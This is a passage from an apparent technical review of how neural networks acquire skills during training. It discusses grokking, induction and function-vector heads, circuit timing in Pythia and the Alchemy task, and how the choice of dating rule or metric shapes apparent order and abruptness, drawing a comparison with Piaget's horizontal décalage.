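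Nanda and colleagues also trained a two-layer attention-only transformer to continue repeated sequences of random tokens, the task that induction heads solve. When the network saw new sequences at every step, the training and test losses dropped abruptly together as induction heads formed. With only 512 training sequences, the network fitted these first and generalized later.

Language models mostly see new text during pretraining, so they probably show no close counterpart to the gap between training and test performance in grokking. But hidden progress doesn't require such a gap, so a circuit could still grow for a long time while a behavioral marker stays flat.

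### Rival explanations of the delay

Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without some form of regularization. Without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests the circuit did not form at all. Weaker weight decay delayed grokking. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

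*Omnigrok* (2022) attributes the delay to a mismatch between the training and test loss landscapes. When a network's weights are large overall, many settings of them fit the training data but fail on new examples. The network quickly reaches one of these settings, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights to a size at which solutions generalize. If so, the delay should be inversely proportional to the strength of the weight decay. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes the earlier evidence for this explanation as observational. It tests how the delay changes when the size of the weights is held fixed at different levels during training. It also cites a report of grokking on images and film reviews without weight decay, while the weights were growing.

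Papers also disagree about when the size of the weights changes. *ILDR* (2026) says that it typically shifts at or after the transition, too late to give an early warning. In Nanda and colleagues' main run, however, the sum of squared weights was already falling throughout circuit formation, before the transition.

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe a competition between a solution that memorizes and one that generalizes. The generalizing solution is slower to learn but more efficient, meaning that it produces larger output scores from weights of the same total size. Memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because there is more to store, while the efficiency of the generalizing solution stays the same. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size. A network that has already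 generalized should go back to memorizing if it is trained further on a set smaller than this, and a network trained on a set near the critical size might generalize only partly. Varma and colleagues predicted and observed both effects, which they called ungrokking and semi-grokking.

This account also uses weight decay, but it explains which solution the network ends up using. If it is right, test accuracy jumps when the network shifts from relying mainly on one solution to relying mainly on the other, which can happen long after the circuit begins to form.

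Other experiments suggest different causes. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) emphasizes the effective learning rate, roughly the size of the updates relative to the weights, and reports that raising it again can induce grokking at any point in training. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting smooth functions. Delayed generalization alone is therefore not evidence that a circuit is forming.

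### Complexity before and after the jump

If grokking replaces a memorized solution with a simpler one, a measure of the network's complexity should fall. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, rounded and simplified a network's weights as far as they could without changing its training loss by more than a set amount, then compressed the result with an ordinary file-compression program. The compressed size peaked during memorization and fell as the network generalized. Networks trained without regularization never generalized, and their compressed size stayed high. Without the simplification step, the compressed size of the weights barely changed during training.

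Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. They used the training data alone to estimate the LLC, which is lower when the loss constrains the weights less. The LLC peaked before validation accuracy jumped, then declined. It kept declining after accuracy had stopped improving, while a measure of the loss landscape's total curvature began to rise. They plot averages over all the seeds, however, which can blur the order of events within a single run.

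Their formulas don't establish that the generalizing solution is simpler. For 1,024 hidden neurons, they give an LLC of at most about 27,000 for the memorizing solution and about 81,000 for a generic generalizing solution. The first formula treats the hidden layer as frozen, and the second would give a lower value if the network effectively used fewer neurons, which Cullen and colleagues acknowledge is possible. The measured decline is better evidence that the generalizing solution is simpler.

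Other measures also give different dates:

- *Less is More* (2025) reports that the local dimension of the network's internal vectors, roughly the number of directions in which they vary, starts to drop as validation accuracy starts to rise. In two runs that did not generalize, it did not drop.
- *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026) reports that a loop appears in the number embeddings around the time of grokking.
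- *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over different directions, falls before generalization.
- Khanh (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, found that the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of directions it uses, settled at least 10,000 steps after generalization.

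The last two findings are compatible, since one concerns when the rank begins to fall and the other when it stops falling. In Khanh's transformer without layer normalization, 87 percent of the fall in rank had already happened when the network generalized. Adding only layer normalization reduced that share to 25 percent. An architectural detail can therefore determine whether most of a structural change happens before or after the behavioral one.

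Khanh also shows that measuring structure only at the moment of the jump can be misleading. Two of his networks looked similarly complex at the jump, with effective ranks of about 46 and 48. After further training, one was still at about 42, while the other had fallen to about 12.

Researchers have also tried to use an early structural signal to predict the jump. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) used a task in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. A signal from the loss landscape came before generalization in all 11 runs where the researchers could date both, and they fitted a formula for the lead:

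$$\Delta t = 0.149\,t_{\text{grok}}^{1.18}.$$

Here $t_{\text{grok}}$ is the step at which the network generalizes. The fit is close ($R^2 = 0.99$), but the formula can't hold for slow runs. The slowest runs took about 115,000 steps to generalize, and the formula gives them a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the warning before training began.

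## Skills that share a mechanism but arrive at different times

Piaget's horizontal décalage is a lag between tasks, such as the two years between when children pass the substance version of the clay task and when they pass the weight version. A neural network would show a similar lag if one mechanism, such as a set of induction heads, supported one skill well before it supported another. Delayed generalization in arithmetic is a lag within one task, where the network answers the training pairs correctly long before it answers the others.

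Researchers can check whether two skills share a mechanism by removing parts of the network and seeing which skills get worse. Four groups of experiments come close to testing for décalage, but none of the researchers were looking for it, and each group lacks some of the evidence needed.

### What counts as décalage in a network

A lag between two skills is a close analogue of Piaget's only if three things hold:

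1. Both skills depend on the same parts. Removing a few heads should damage both, and by more than removing other heads from the same layers.
2. Both skills have dates from the same training run, and the gap between the dates is larger than the spacing of the checkpoints.
3. The gap remains when researchers change the metric or the threshold that dates each skill.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that an ablation of the final model applies only to that checkpoint. Two skills could start on separate heads and end up using the same ones, and an ablation after training would make them look as if they had always shared a mechanism. Xu and Yao's group found that heads do change function during training, so evidence that two skills share a mechanism should come from ablations done around the time the later skill appears.

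The dates when the two skills appear should come from the same training run, because batch size and context size can shift when induction heads form by a large factor. It also helps to measure both skills before either fades, as in-context learning did in some of Singh and colleagues' small models.

Two skills that share a mechanism can appear at different times because of how they are scored. Suppose that a model's chance of getting each token of an answer right rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, at the same rate on two tasks. If the first task has one-token answers, accuracy reaches one half at step 5,000. If the second has five-token answers and the errors are independent, accuracy is the fifth power of that chance and reaches one half at about step 8,700. The gap of 3,700 steps comes from marking an answer wrong unless every token is right.

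### Copying, translation and template matching

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated random text, but argue that the same heads can also handle more abstract patterns. There, the head looks for something similar to the current token instead of an exact match, then predicts something similar to what followed it. Olsson and colleagues illustrate this with three heads from their largest model, which has 40 layers and 13 billion weights.

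| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Template matching | 8 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

(Their text places the template-matching head in layer 26 instead of layer 8.)

In a passage given in English, French and German, the translation head attended at each word to the word in an earlier language whose translation came next. Its attention jumped around where word order differed between the languages. The head did not always directly raise the probability of the right translation, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output further.

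The third head was tested on lines of two random words that followed one of four templates, each line ending in a colon and the number of its template. After "January bird", the head attended mostly to "April fish", which follows the same template, and not to "grey bird", which only shares a word. On a range of similar problems, about 65 percent of its attention from the colons went to the correct positions, compared with about 25 percent if it were spread evenly over the earlier labels.

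This suggests that one head can have two skills, but it doesn't show that the two skills depend on the same parts. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on this model, so they inferred what the heads do from where they attend and how they directly affect the output. They rate the argument as showing only plausibility. The examples are also three separate heads. The model may do most of its literal copying with heads like the one in layer 21 and most of its translation with others. If so, losing the translation head would hardly affect copying. The translation head's copying score of 0.20 supports this possibility, because on random text the head attends where an induction head should but adds little to the probability of the token it finds.

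Nobody has measured when translation and template matching emerge during training. Olsson and colleagues examined these skills only in the finished model. Its 14 saved checkpoints come at doubling step counts, so even testing the skills at every checkpoint might not reveal a gap of less than a factor of two in step count.

One of their explanations predicts a gap between when copying and translation appear. They suggest that a head might copy literally when it reads its input directly and match abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, which may represent an English word and its French equivalent in similar ways. If so, the head could not translate until those layers had learned similar representations for the two words, even if its own mechanism had already formed. Their other explanation is that copying is a special case of the abstract skill, as translating English into English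 would be. In that case, there is no obvious reason for translation to appear later.

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024), a study of attention heads that link words by grammar or meaning, comes closest to dating these skills. In the model it studied, in-context learning developed in three stages. Context began to lower the model's loss at the beginning of training. After 400 steps, the model answered in the format of the examples, such as "0" or "1". It could work out the pattern behind the answers only after 1,000 or 2,000 steps. Within the last two stages, it typically learned harder tasks later.

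The paper attributes both the falling loss and the correct format to copying. But the heads' copying scores began to rise only at step 200, after the loss had started to benefit from context, so copying can't explain the start of that benefit. The scores of some other heads began to fall at step 1,000, about when the model started to find patterns. Without an intervention, the timing doesn't show that one change caused another. The order of the last two steps is also partly inevitable because every correct answer is in the correct format, so a model can't reliably get the pattern right before the format. Similarly, some of Piaget's later behaviors contained the earlier ones.

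### The ICL score and learning from examples

Olsson and colleagues discuss two meanings of "in-context learning", the ability that the ICL score measures and few-shot learning from worked examples in the prompt. They chose the first because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, and they assumed that it correlates with the second on average. If induction heads produced both skills, any lag between them would be a candidate for décalage.

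Yin and Steinhardt's comparison of induction heads with function-vector heads tests whether they do. A function vector represents a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and researchers can extract it from a model and insert it again. To find the heads that carry it, Yin and Steinhardt used a method from earlier work:

1. They gave the model prompts with ten examples of a task and averaged each head's output over the prompts.
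2. They shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer taught the task.
3. They replaced one head's output on the shuffled prompts with its average from the intact ones, and measured how much more strongly the model predicted the right answer.

The gain is the head's function-vector score. The check was to add together the average outputs of the top 2 percent of heads and insert the sum a third of the way through the model. With shuffled examples in the prompt, this restored most of the lost accuracy in nearly all the models, though not in Pythia 2.8B.

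In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 percent of function-vector heads and the top 2 percent of induction heads did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But heads of one kind usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other kind's score, so the two scores are related.

Earlier ablations gave misleading results because of this relation. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the strongest induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks that they had not used to find the function-vector heads.

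The control leaves in place any head that is strong on both measures, which is a drawback for the question of décalage because such a head could be a shared part of the mechanism, though there are few of them. In the larger models, the ICL score depended more on induction heads, so the two skills seem to rely mostly on different heads. In the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, which would fit a shared mechanism. But that model has only 48 heads, so its top 2 percent is a single head, and removing either kind affected its ICL score no more than removing random heads did.

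Yin and Steinhardt followed seven Pythia models through eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens). Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens) and kept getting stronger until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy depends on function-vector heads in the finished model, but it began to improve when the induction heads appeared and then rose gradually throughout training.

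Something else, most obviously induction heads, may have produced the early accuracy. The ablations were all done on finished models, so they can't show which heads the model relied on at, say, step 5,000. Ablating both kinds of head at the checkpoints between 1,000 and 16,000 would show whether few-shot learning moved from one mechanism to another.

The gap between the two skills is also hard to define. The training curves that Yin and Steinhardt describe include few-shot accuracy but not the ICL score. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the ICL score had finished falling by 5 billion tokens. Few-shot accuracy has no such end point, so when it emerges depends on the threshold we choose. Its first rise coincides with the induction heads, but it nears its final value much later.

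Many of the heads that finished training with strong function-vector scores had first been induction heads, some of them as strong as the specialized induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

Two explanations have been proposed for how induction heads relate to function-vector heads. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, which later replace them because they work better for few-shot tasks. This fits the order in which the two appear, but some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, a function-vector head may combine induction with another mechanism, and its induction score may fall because its attention serves more purposes. If so, function-vector heads with low induction scores should matter less,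 but removing them did considerable damage.

If the first explanation is right, few-shot learning depends on induction heads mainly during training, since a model might need them to develop function-vector heads but stop using them afterward. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see what happens to function-vector heads. Another test would be to delay induction heads with Wang and Murfet's reweighting, which delayed the induction circuit in a two-layer model. If function-vector heads were delayed by the same amount, they probably build on induction heads.

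### Two tasks that use induction heads in Pythia

Two other tasks share a component more clearly, since induction heads contribute to both. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed four simple tasks through the training of the Pythia models. In one, the model has to finish "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In another, indirect object identification, it has to finish "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

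Each task also needs attention heads of its own. The year task uses successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The name task takes several more steps. Induction heads and, in most of the models, duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. A second group of heads uses this information to reduce the attention that name-mover heads pay to "John", and the name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output. Copy-suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name.

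Tigges and colleagues searched each checkpoint for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 percent of the model's performance on a task. They then scored the heads in that set for each kind of behavior and added up the scores. Components and abilities appeared in this order:

| Component or ability | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Induction heads | Soon after 2 billion tokens in most models |
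| Successor heads | At about the same time |
| Finishing the year | Immediately after the induction heads |
| Name-mover heads | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
| Copy-suppression heads | In the same range, at varying speeds |
| Finishing the sentence with the right name | With the name-mover heads or just after |

Two skills that use induction heads may arrive several billion tokens apart in the same runs, which is closer to décalage than anything in the other experiments. The later skill seems to appear only after the formation of name-mover heads, which the earlier skill doesn't need.

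The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because Tigges and colleagues showed that the same type of head contributes to both tasks, but not that the same individual heads do. A model of this kind has several induction heads, and the two tasks might use different ones. Even in the two-layer model that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied, one induction head was more specialized for code than the other.

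The dates assigned to the components also depend partly on when the model learns the abilities they are supposed to explain. The researchers counted a head's score only if the head belonged to the circuit for a task, and they note that circuits are generally not meaningful at early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly. An induction head that formed before the model could do the task might therefore not be counted until the model had learned it. Scoring every head at every checkpoint would avoid this problem.

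The two skills also have different metrics. For the year task, the researchers subtracted the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. For the name task, they used the difference between the scores (logits) of the two names, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.02 and "John" 0.01, and later gives them 0.4 and 0.2. The logit difference is 0.69 both times, but the probability difference grows from 0.01 to 0.2. A probability difference can therefore rise because the model has learned that a name comes next, with no change in which name it prefers. Measuring both tasks in both ways would show how much of the gap in timing remains.

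After the first 1,000 steps, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, apart. The range in which name-mover heads appeared therefore covers only about four checkpoints, so the order in an individual model could depend on just one or two of them.

Model size affected the two skills differently. All models with at least 160 million weights learned the year task at about the same rate. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, and the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, learned more like the one with 160 million. The lag between the skills therefore probably varies between models, whereas children usually master the clay tasks at similar intervals.

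Both skills stayed stable after they appeared, even though the heads behind them changed. In the 160-million-weight model, one name-mover head acquired its role after 4 billion tokens and suddenly lost it at 30 billion, while other heads took over. Yet Tigges and colleagues found that the share of each step in the name circuit that depended on the kinds of heads they had identified stayed fairly constant, generally above 50 percent. A test of whether two skills share parts could therefore give different results at different checkpoints if it compares individual heads, but the same result if it compares types of head.

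### Longer problems with the same hidden structure

A small artificial task gives researchers more control over what makes one problem harder than another. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) trained four-layer transformers with about 2 million weights on a game called Alchemy. Each round has eight stones, which differ in color, size, roundness and reward. The stones sit at the corners of an imaginary cube, and a potion turns a stone into one of its neighbors along an edge. Potions come in pairs that undo each other. The potions' effects change between rounds, so the model has to work them out from examples in its context.

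Two tasks used this structure in different ways. In composition, the model saw every single-potion change and had to predict the result of two to five potions in a row. In decomposition, it saw the results of sequences of two to five potions and had to work out the effect of a single potion. Both require the model to infer the same cube. Composition took about the same amount of training for every length, but decomposition needed more training for longer sequences.

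To find out what caused the delay, Saha and colleagues split the accuracy into three factors:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(A)\;P(B \mid A)\;P(C \mid A \text{ and } B).$$

For decomposition, $A$ means that the model names one of the eight stones in the round, out of 108 possible. $B$ means that it names one of the four stones that the potion can produce, and $C$ that it names the right one. The models soon learned $A$ and then got stuck at 12.5 percent accuracy, which is what the formula gives for guessing among the eight stones ($1 \times 0.5 \times 0.25$). With longer sequences, they stayed stuck longer. Once they learned $B$, they learned $C$ soon afterwards, so almost all of the delay came from learning $B$.

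But the researchers trained a separate model for each length, so the learning times come from different runs. Because they didn't look for the circuits involved, they also can't say whether the models used the same mechanism for two potions as for five. They did try freezing one layer at a time partway through training. When they froze a transformer layer soon after the model had learned to name stones from the round, this delayed the later steps and sometimes prevented them. Freezing the embedding usually mattered less. This shows that the layers still had to change, but not that two skills rely on the same parts of them.

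In decomposition, longer sequences also came with longer contexts. The model saw 48 examples of two-potion sequences but 240 of five-potion sequences, and its input grew from 581 tokens to 3,605. In composition, the input stayed between 270 and 273 tokens. Context length could therefore explain why only decomposition became slower. In Muşat and colleagues' derivation, the wait before learning grows with the square of the number of examples, so five times as many examples would take 25 times as long. The delay in Alchemy seems much smaller. The researchers stopped freezing layers at around epoch 382 for two-potion examples and epoch 744 for five-potion examples, and these end points probably track when the models learned the task. So the quadratic law doesn't hold here, but context length may still have a weaker effect.

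Saha and colleagues suggest that the shape of the cube may explain why they found no delay for longer compositions, when other researchers have usually found that performance gets worse with more steps. Potions that undo each other cancel out, and Saha and colleagues excluded sequences that visit a stone twice or end where they began. On a cube, every remaining four-potion sequence leads to a stone that two potions could have reached, so a longer question is not always a harder one.

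Failed runs also complicate the comparison. For each task and length, the researchers trained 54 models with different settings and random seeds, then analyzed the run that converged earliest for each seed. All of the two-potion decomposition runs learned the whole task, but only about 13 percent of the five-potion runs did. Having far fewer successful runs to choose from tends, by itself, to make the earliest one later. The delay is visible across whole accuracy curves, so it doesn't depend on a threshold, but some of it may come from this selection.

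In a third version of the game, the model learned two partial skills at different times in the same run. The researchers hid all examples of one pair of potions, which splits the cube into two halves, and then asked about those potions. The right answer always lies in the half that doesn't contain the starting stone. The model learned to pick the right stone within the correct half at epochs 100 to 240, when it was still guessing between the halves. It learned to choose the half at epochs 220 to 320, though one might expect it to learn this first.

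Choosing the stone ran ahead of choosing the half because the model used the rewards. A stone with a reward of 15, for example, always has neighbors with a reward of 1, so the model could find likely neighbors without knowing the rest of the cube. This made it worse at choosing the half for a while, because two of a stone's three neighbors are in the wrong half. When the researchers hid the queried stone's reward at test time, choosing the half ran ahead of choosing the stone at the same checkpoints.

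The reversal resembles the experiment in which a toy bear messes up the row of counters, because in both cases changing the question changes when a skill seems to arrive, even though the learner is the same. The order in which a network seems to acquire two skills may therefore depend partly on the test, even when both are timed in the same run with the same metric.

### Why the later skill might be late

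Even if an experiment found two skills that use the same attention heads but appear at different times in training, and the gap remained under every metric, we still would not know why one skill came later. The experiments suggest three possible reasons.

A skill may arrive later because examples of it are rarer in the training data. Tigges and colleagues raise this possibility to explain why Pythia models of different sizes, which all train on the same text, learn the same tasks at about the same time. They cite an earlier hypothesis that models learn skills in order of how often the skills are useful. Repeated names are presumably more common in the training text than passages in three languages, so on this hypothesis literal copying would come before translation. But a complete and general shared mechanism should work on rare patterns as soon as it works on common ones. A delay that depends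 on frequency implies that the model still has to learn something specific to the rare skill. Researchers could test whether frequency causes the delay by adding more examples of the rare skill and seeing whether the gap shrinks.

The later skill may have harder items. One mechanism can pass an easy test before a hard one simply because it is still getting stronger. Suppose that an induction head gives the right token an attention score $s$ points above all the others. Among $N$ tokens, the right one then receives a share of attention equal to

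$$\frac{e^s}{e^s + N - 1},$$

which passes one half when $s = \ln(N-1)$. That happens at 2.2 for 10 tokens and 4.6 for 100. If $s$ grows at a steady rate, the head succeeds on the longer text about twice as late, without any new part. To test for difficulty, researchers could artificially strengthen the shared heads at an early checkpoint. If the harder skill appears, the heads were just too weak.

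The later skill may also need an extra component, as the name task needs name-mover heads. Researchers could test this by adapting Singh and colleagues' clamping method to supply the missing component early. If the two skills then arrive together, the missing component explains the gap. The shared mechanism would be necessary for both skills but not sufficient for the later one, so there would be less reason to expect them to arrive together in normal training.

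These reasons can overlap. A model may need an extra component for translation and learn it slowly because translations are rare. In Alchemy, longer sequences involved both harder inferences and longer inputs.

Psychologists face the same problem without these tools. Calling the gap between conserving substance and conserving weight a horizontal décalage doesn't explain why weight comes two years later. Brainerd's complaint about the thumb-sucking child applies here too. The label also makes the theory harder to refute, because researchers can count abilities that appear together as evidence of a shared structure and classify those that appear apart as décalage.

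Calling a lag in a network décalage risks the same mistake. Researchers can avoid it by measuring the frequency of the data, the strength of the heads and the presence of other components separately from the skills. None of the four candidates meets all three conditions so far, and the table lists the reason for each.

| Candidate | Same parts? | Dates from one run? | Gap independent of the metric? | Verdict |
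|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying against translation and template matching | Plausible at the end of training, with no ablation | None for translation or template matching | Unknown without dates | Open |
| ICL score against few-shot accuracy | Mostly different heads in large models, though some change from one kind to the other | Few-shot accuracy only; it starts to rise as induction heads form | No, because few-shot accuracy rises gradually | Two skills with one name |
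| Finishing a year against finishing a sentence with the right name, in Pythia | Same type of head, not necessarily the same heads | Yes, but possibly only one or two checkpoints apart | Untested, with a different metric for each task | Closest case; the later skill needs an extra component |
| Alchemy with shorter and longer sequences | Unknown; nobody has located the circuits | No, a separate model for each length | Probably, though it comes from selected successful runs | Delay could come from harder problems or longer contexts |

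## Comparing the cases on one time scale

The experiments so far measure time in steps, epochs or tokens, and the runs last from 10,000 steps to more than a million. To compare them, the table below gives the time of the later change divided by the time of the earlier one. This ratio is the same in steps and in tokens if the number of tokens per step is constant. Where the checkpoints leave the times uncertain, the table gives every ratio consistent with them.

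| Study and model | Markers in the order they changed | Later date ÷ earlier date | Runs | Intervention during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small transformers | Loss, ICL score and prefix-matching scores, order not reported | At most 3 | One per model | Smeared keys brought the heads and the ICL gain forward |
| Olsson and colleagues, full-scale models | The same | At most 4 | One per model | None |
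| Aoyama and colleagues, transformers on web text | Prefix-matching score, then accuracy on repeated text | About 1 to 5, depending on batch and context size | Three for six settings, otherwise one | None on the heads |
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer language model | Composition scores, then previous-token scores, then prefix-matching and ICL scores | 7, then 1.3 | One for head scores, five for loss and LLC | None, but Wang and Murfet later moved the circuit by reweighting the data |
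| Singh and colleagues, label task | Induction strength and loss together | Not separated | Five | Clamping parts of the circuit sharpened or removed the drop in the loss |
| Chen and colleagues, BERT | Attachment score, then BLiMP accuracy | At most 1.5 | Three | A penalty on syntactic attention delayed or prevented both changes |
| Nanda and colleagues, modular addition | Excluded loss, then test accuracy | About 7 | Five | Indirect: without weight decay, neither changed |
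| Yin and Steinhardt, seven Pythia models | Induction heads, then function-vector heads | About 16 | One per model | None |
| Xu, three one-billion-parameter models | Three induction heads, then sinks in half of all heads | 5 to 26 in OLMo, 13 to 280 in Pythia, at least 5 in OLMoE | One per model | None |
| Yao and colleagues, Pythia 1B | Agreement accuracy, then the main head of the finished model | At most 35 | One | None |

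The ranges for Xu come from the checkpoints on either side of each change. OLMo acquired its third induction head between 10 and 23 billion tokens, and the share of its heads that were sinks reached half between 117 and 264 billion. The ratio of the second token count to the first therefore lies between about 5 (117/23) and 26 (264/10), and the published figure of 11.5 is one value in that range.

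Where researchers could put the changes in order, some part of the mechanism usually changed before the behavior, as with composition in the two-layer language model, syntactic attention in BERT and the trigonometric method in modular addition. But an ability can't appear before the last part it needs, so this order is weak evidence that researchers have found the right parts. In Yao and colleagues' case, the behavior came first because other heads already produced it before the finished model's main head took over from them.

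The lags vary much more than the order does. In BERT, the structural and behavioral changes are at most a factor of 1.5 apart, while in modular addition they are about a factor of 7 apart. The longest lags are between two structures, such as induction heads and attention sinks, and nobody has shown that the later structure depends on the earlier one.

### How the dating rule can reverse the order

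These ratios are only roughly comparable because the studies date changes in different ways. Suppose that marker A and marker B each rise from 0 to 1 along a logistic curve. A is centered at step 10 with a width of 1, and B at step 12 with a width of 3:

$$A(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-10)}},\qquad B(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(t-12)/3}}.$$

| Rule for dating the change | Date of A | Date of B | Which is first |
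|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of the rise | 7.8 | 5.4 | B |
| 27 percent of the rise | 9.0 | 9.0 | Tie |
| 50 percent of the rise, which is also the steepest point | 10.0 | 12.0 | A |
| Break formula with Δ = 1 | 8.6 | 8.0 | B |
| Break formula with Δ = 10 | 4.6 | 5.5 | A |
| Slope falls back below 0.01 per step | 14.6 | 22.3 | A |

The curves are the same in every row, but the slower marker starts first and finishes last. The order can change even under a single rule. The break formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT puts B first when Δ is below about 4 steps and A first when it is above. Mixing rules makes the order even less reliable. Dating A by its midpoint and B by its break with Δ = 1 puts B ahead by 2 steps, while swapping the rules puts A ahead by 3.4 steps.

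Something similar happens in Xu's data for OLMo. The model had three induction heads by 23 billion tokens, but one of the finished model's three induction heads didn't pass the selectivity threshold until the final checkpoint, at 3,048 billion. Induction therefore comes before the sinks if we date it by the number of heads, and after them if we date it by when the final circuit was complete.

Each rule suits a different kind of marker:

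- **Crossing a threshold** works for markers with a fixed scale, such as a prefix-matching score, and for tasks that a model either passes or fails. The date stays at the same step if we plot training on a logarithmic axis. But half of the rise in probability and half of the fall in loss can happen at different steps, and a head that gains and loses its pattern crosses the threshold more than once.
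- **The sharpest bend** works for a marker that stays flat for a long time and then rises, like BERT's attachment score. Researchers don't need to know the final value, but they do need to choose Δ and a time axis. The formula also returns a date for any curve, including one that contains only noise.
- **Zero slope after smoothing** works for a marker with peaks and troughs, like the LLC. A peak stays at the same step under any smooth, increasing rescaling of the marker or of time. But this rule dates the boundaries between changes instead of the changes themselves, and a single logistic rise has no point of zero slope. The researcher then has to set a tolerance, as Hoogland and colleagues did for two of their boundaries.

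It makes most sense to compare a behavioral marker with a structural one by reporting the 10, 50 and 90 percent points of both. If one marker leads at all three, the order doesn't depend on which threshold dates the change. If the order changes between them, the markers overlap, and which came first depends on the threshold.

### What an average loss can hide

The loss curve also differs between the cases. It has a small bump when induction heads form and a steep drop when syntactic attention forms, but it has neither feature when composition in the two-layer model and the trigonometric method in modular addition begin to develop.

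The average loss can fall smoothly even if a model learns each skill abruptly. Suppose a model learns many skills, and each lowers the loss by the same amount along a logistic curve with a width of one step, so that each drop takes 4.4 steps to go from 10 to 90 percent complete. If the model learns a new skill every 2 steps, the slope of the total loss varies by only 0.2 percent. If it learns one every 4 steps, the slope varies by 14 percent, which noise could easily hide. A separate drop becomes obvious only when the skills are learned further apart, or when one lowers the loss much more than the others.

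Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such drops by splitting the loss in two ways, by example and by direction of movement in the space of weights. Their method, called POLCA, has four steps:

1. At regular checkpoints, they find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, excluding directions they have already found.
2. For each example and direction $b$, they estimate how much of the change in loss came from movement along $b$. To a first approximation, this is the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance the weights moved along it,
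$$\langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$
where $x$ is the example and $\theta_t$ the weights at checkpoint $t$. They add a correction for curvature.
3. They add up these changes over training, which gives one loss curve per example and direction.
4. They group the examples whose curves along a direction have similar shapes.

POLCA was tested on a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Adding each digit is one skill, and carrying a 1 from the previous column is another. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the digit positions but not the carrying. In the best group, only 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry. With POLCA, the best group reached 97 percent.

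Kangaslahti and colleagues call a breakthrough hidden if it happens after step 1,000, when the average loss has flattened. Of the POLCA groups, 36 percent had a hidden breakthrough, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. They also trained a 40-million-weight model on Wikipedia, where the groups matched grammatical patterns, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them fell while the loss on similar-looking list items rose, so the two partly canceled out in the average.

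The 36 percent figure is probably too high. The definition of an abrupt event uses the break formula, which requires only that the sharpest bend come late, however small it is. If its sign isn't changed for a falling loss, the formula can also pick out the end of a drop that began before step 1,000. The researchers also kept only directions and tokens on which the loss fell overall, which removed almost half of the tokens for an average direction in the addition model. The recovery of carrying is better evidence, because the researchers knew in advance what the skill was.

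They acknowledge that a direction may mix several concepts and that the method needs closely spaced checkpoints, which take a lot of resources for large models. They also refined the Wikipedia labels by hand. Still, the results suggest that many small changes could have overlapped in the last training stage of Hoogland and colleagues' language model, where the loss fell for no visible reason. Testing this would require running POLCA on that model and checking whether any of the groups depends on particular heads.

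### Abrupt gains that come from the metric

A loss curve can hide abrupt changes, and an accuracy curve can create them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about model size. Other researchers had described "emergent abilities" that small models lack and large models suddenly have. Schaeffer and colleagues start from a loss per token that falls smoothly with the number of weights $N$:

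$$L_{\text{token}}(N)=\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{\alpha},\quad \alpha<0, \qquad p=e^{-L_{\text{token}}},\qquad \text{accuracy}\approx p^{K}.$$

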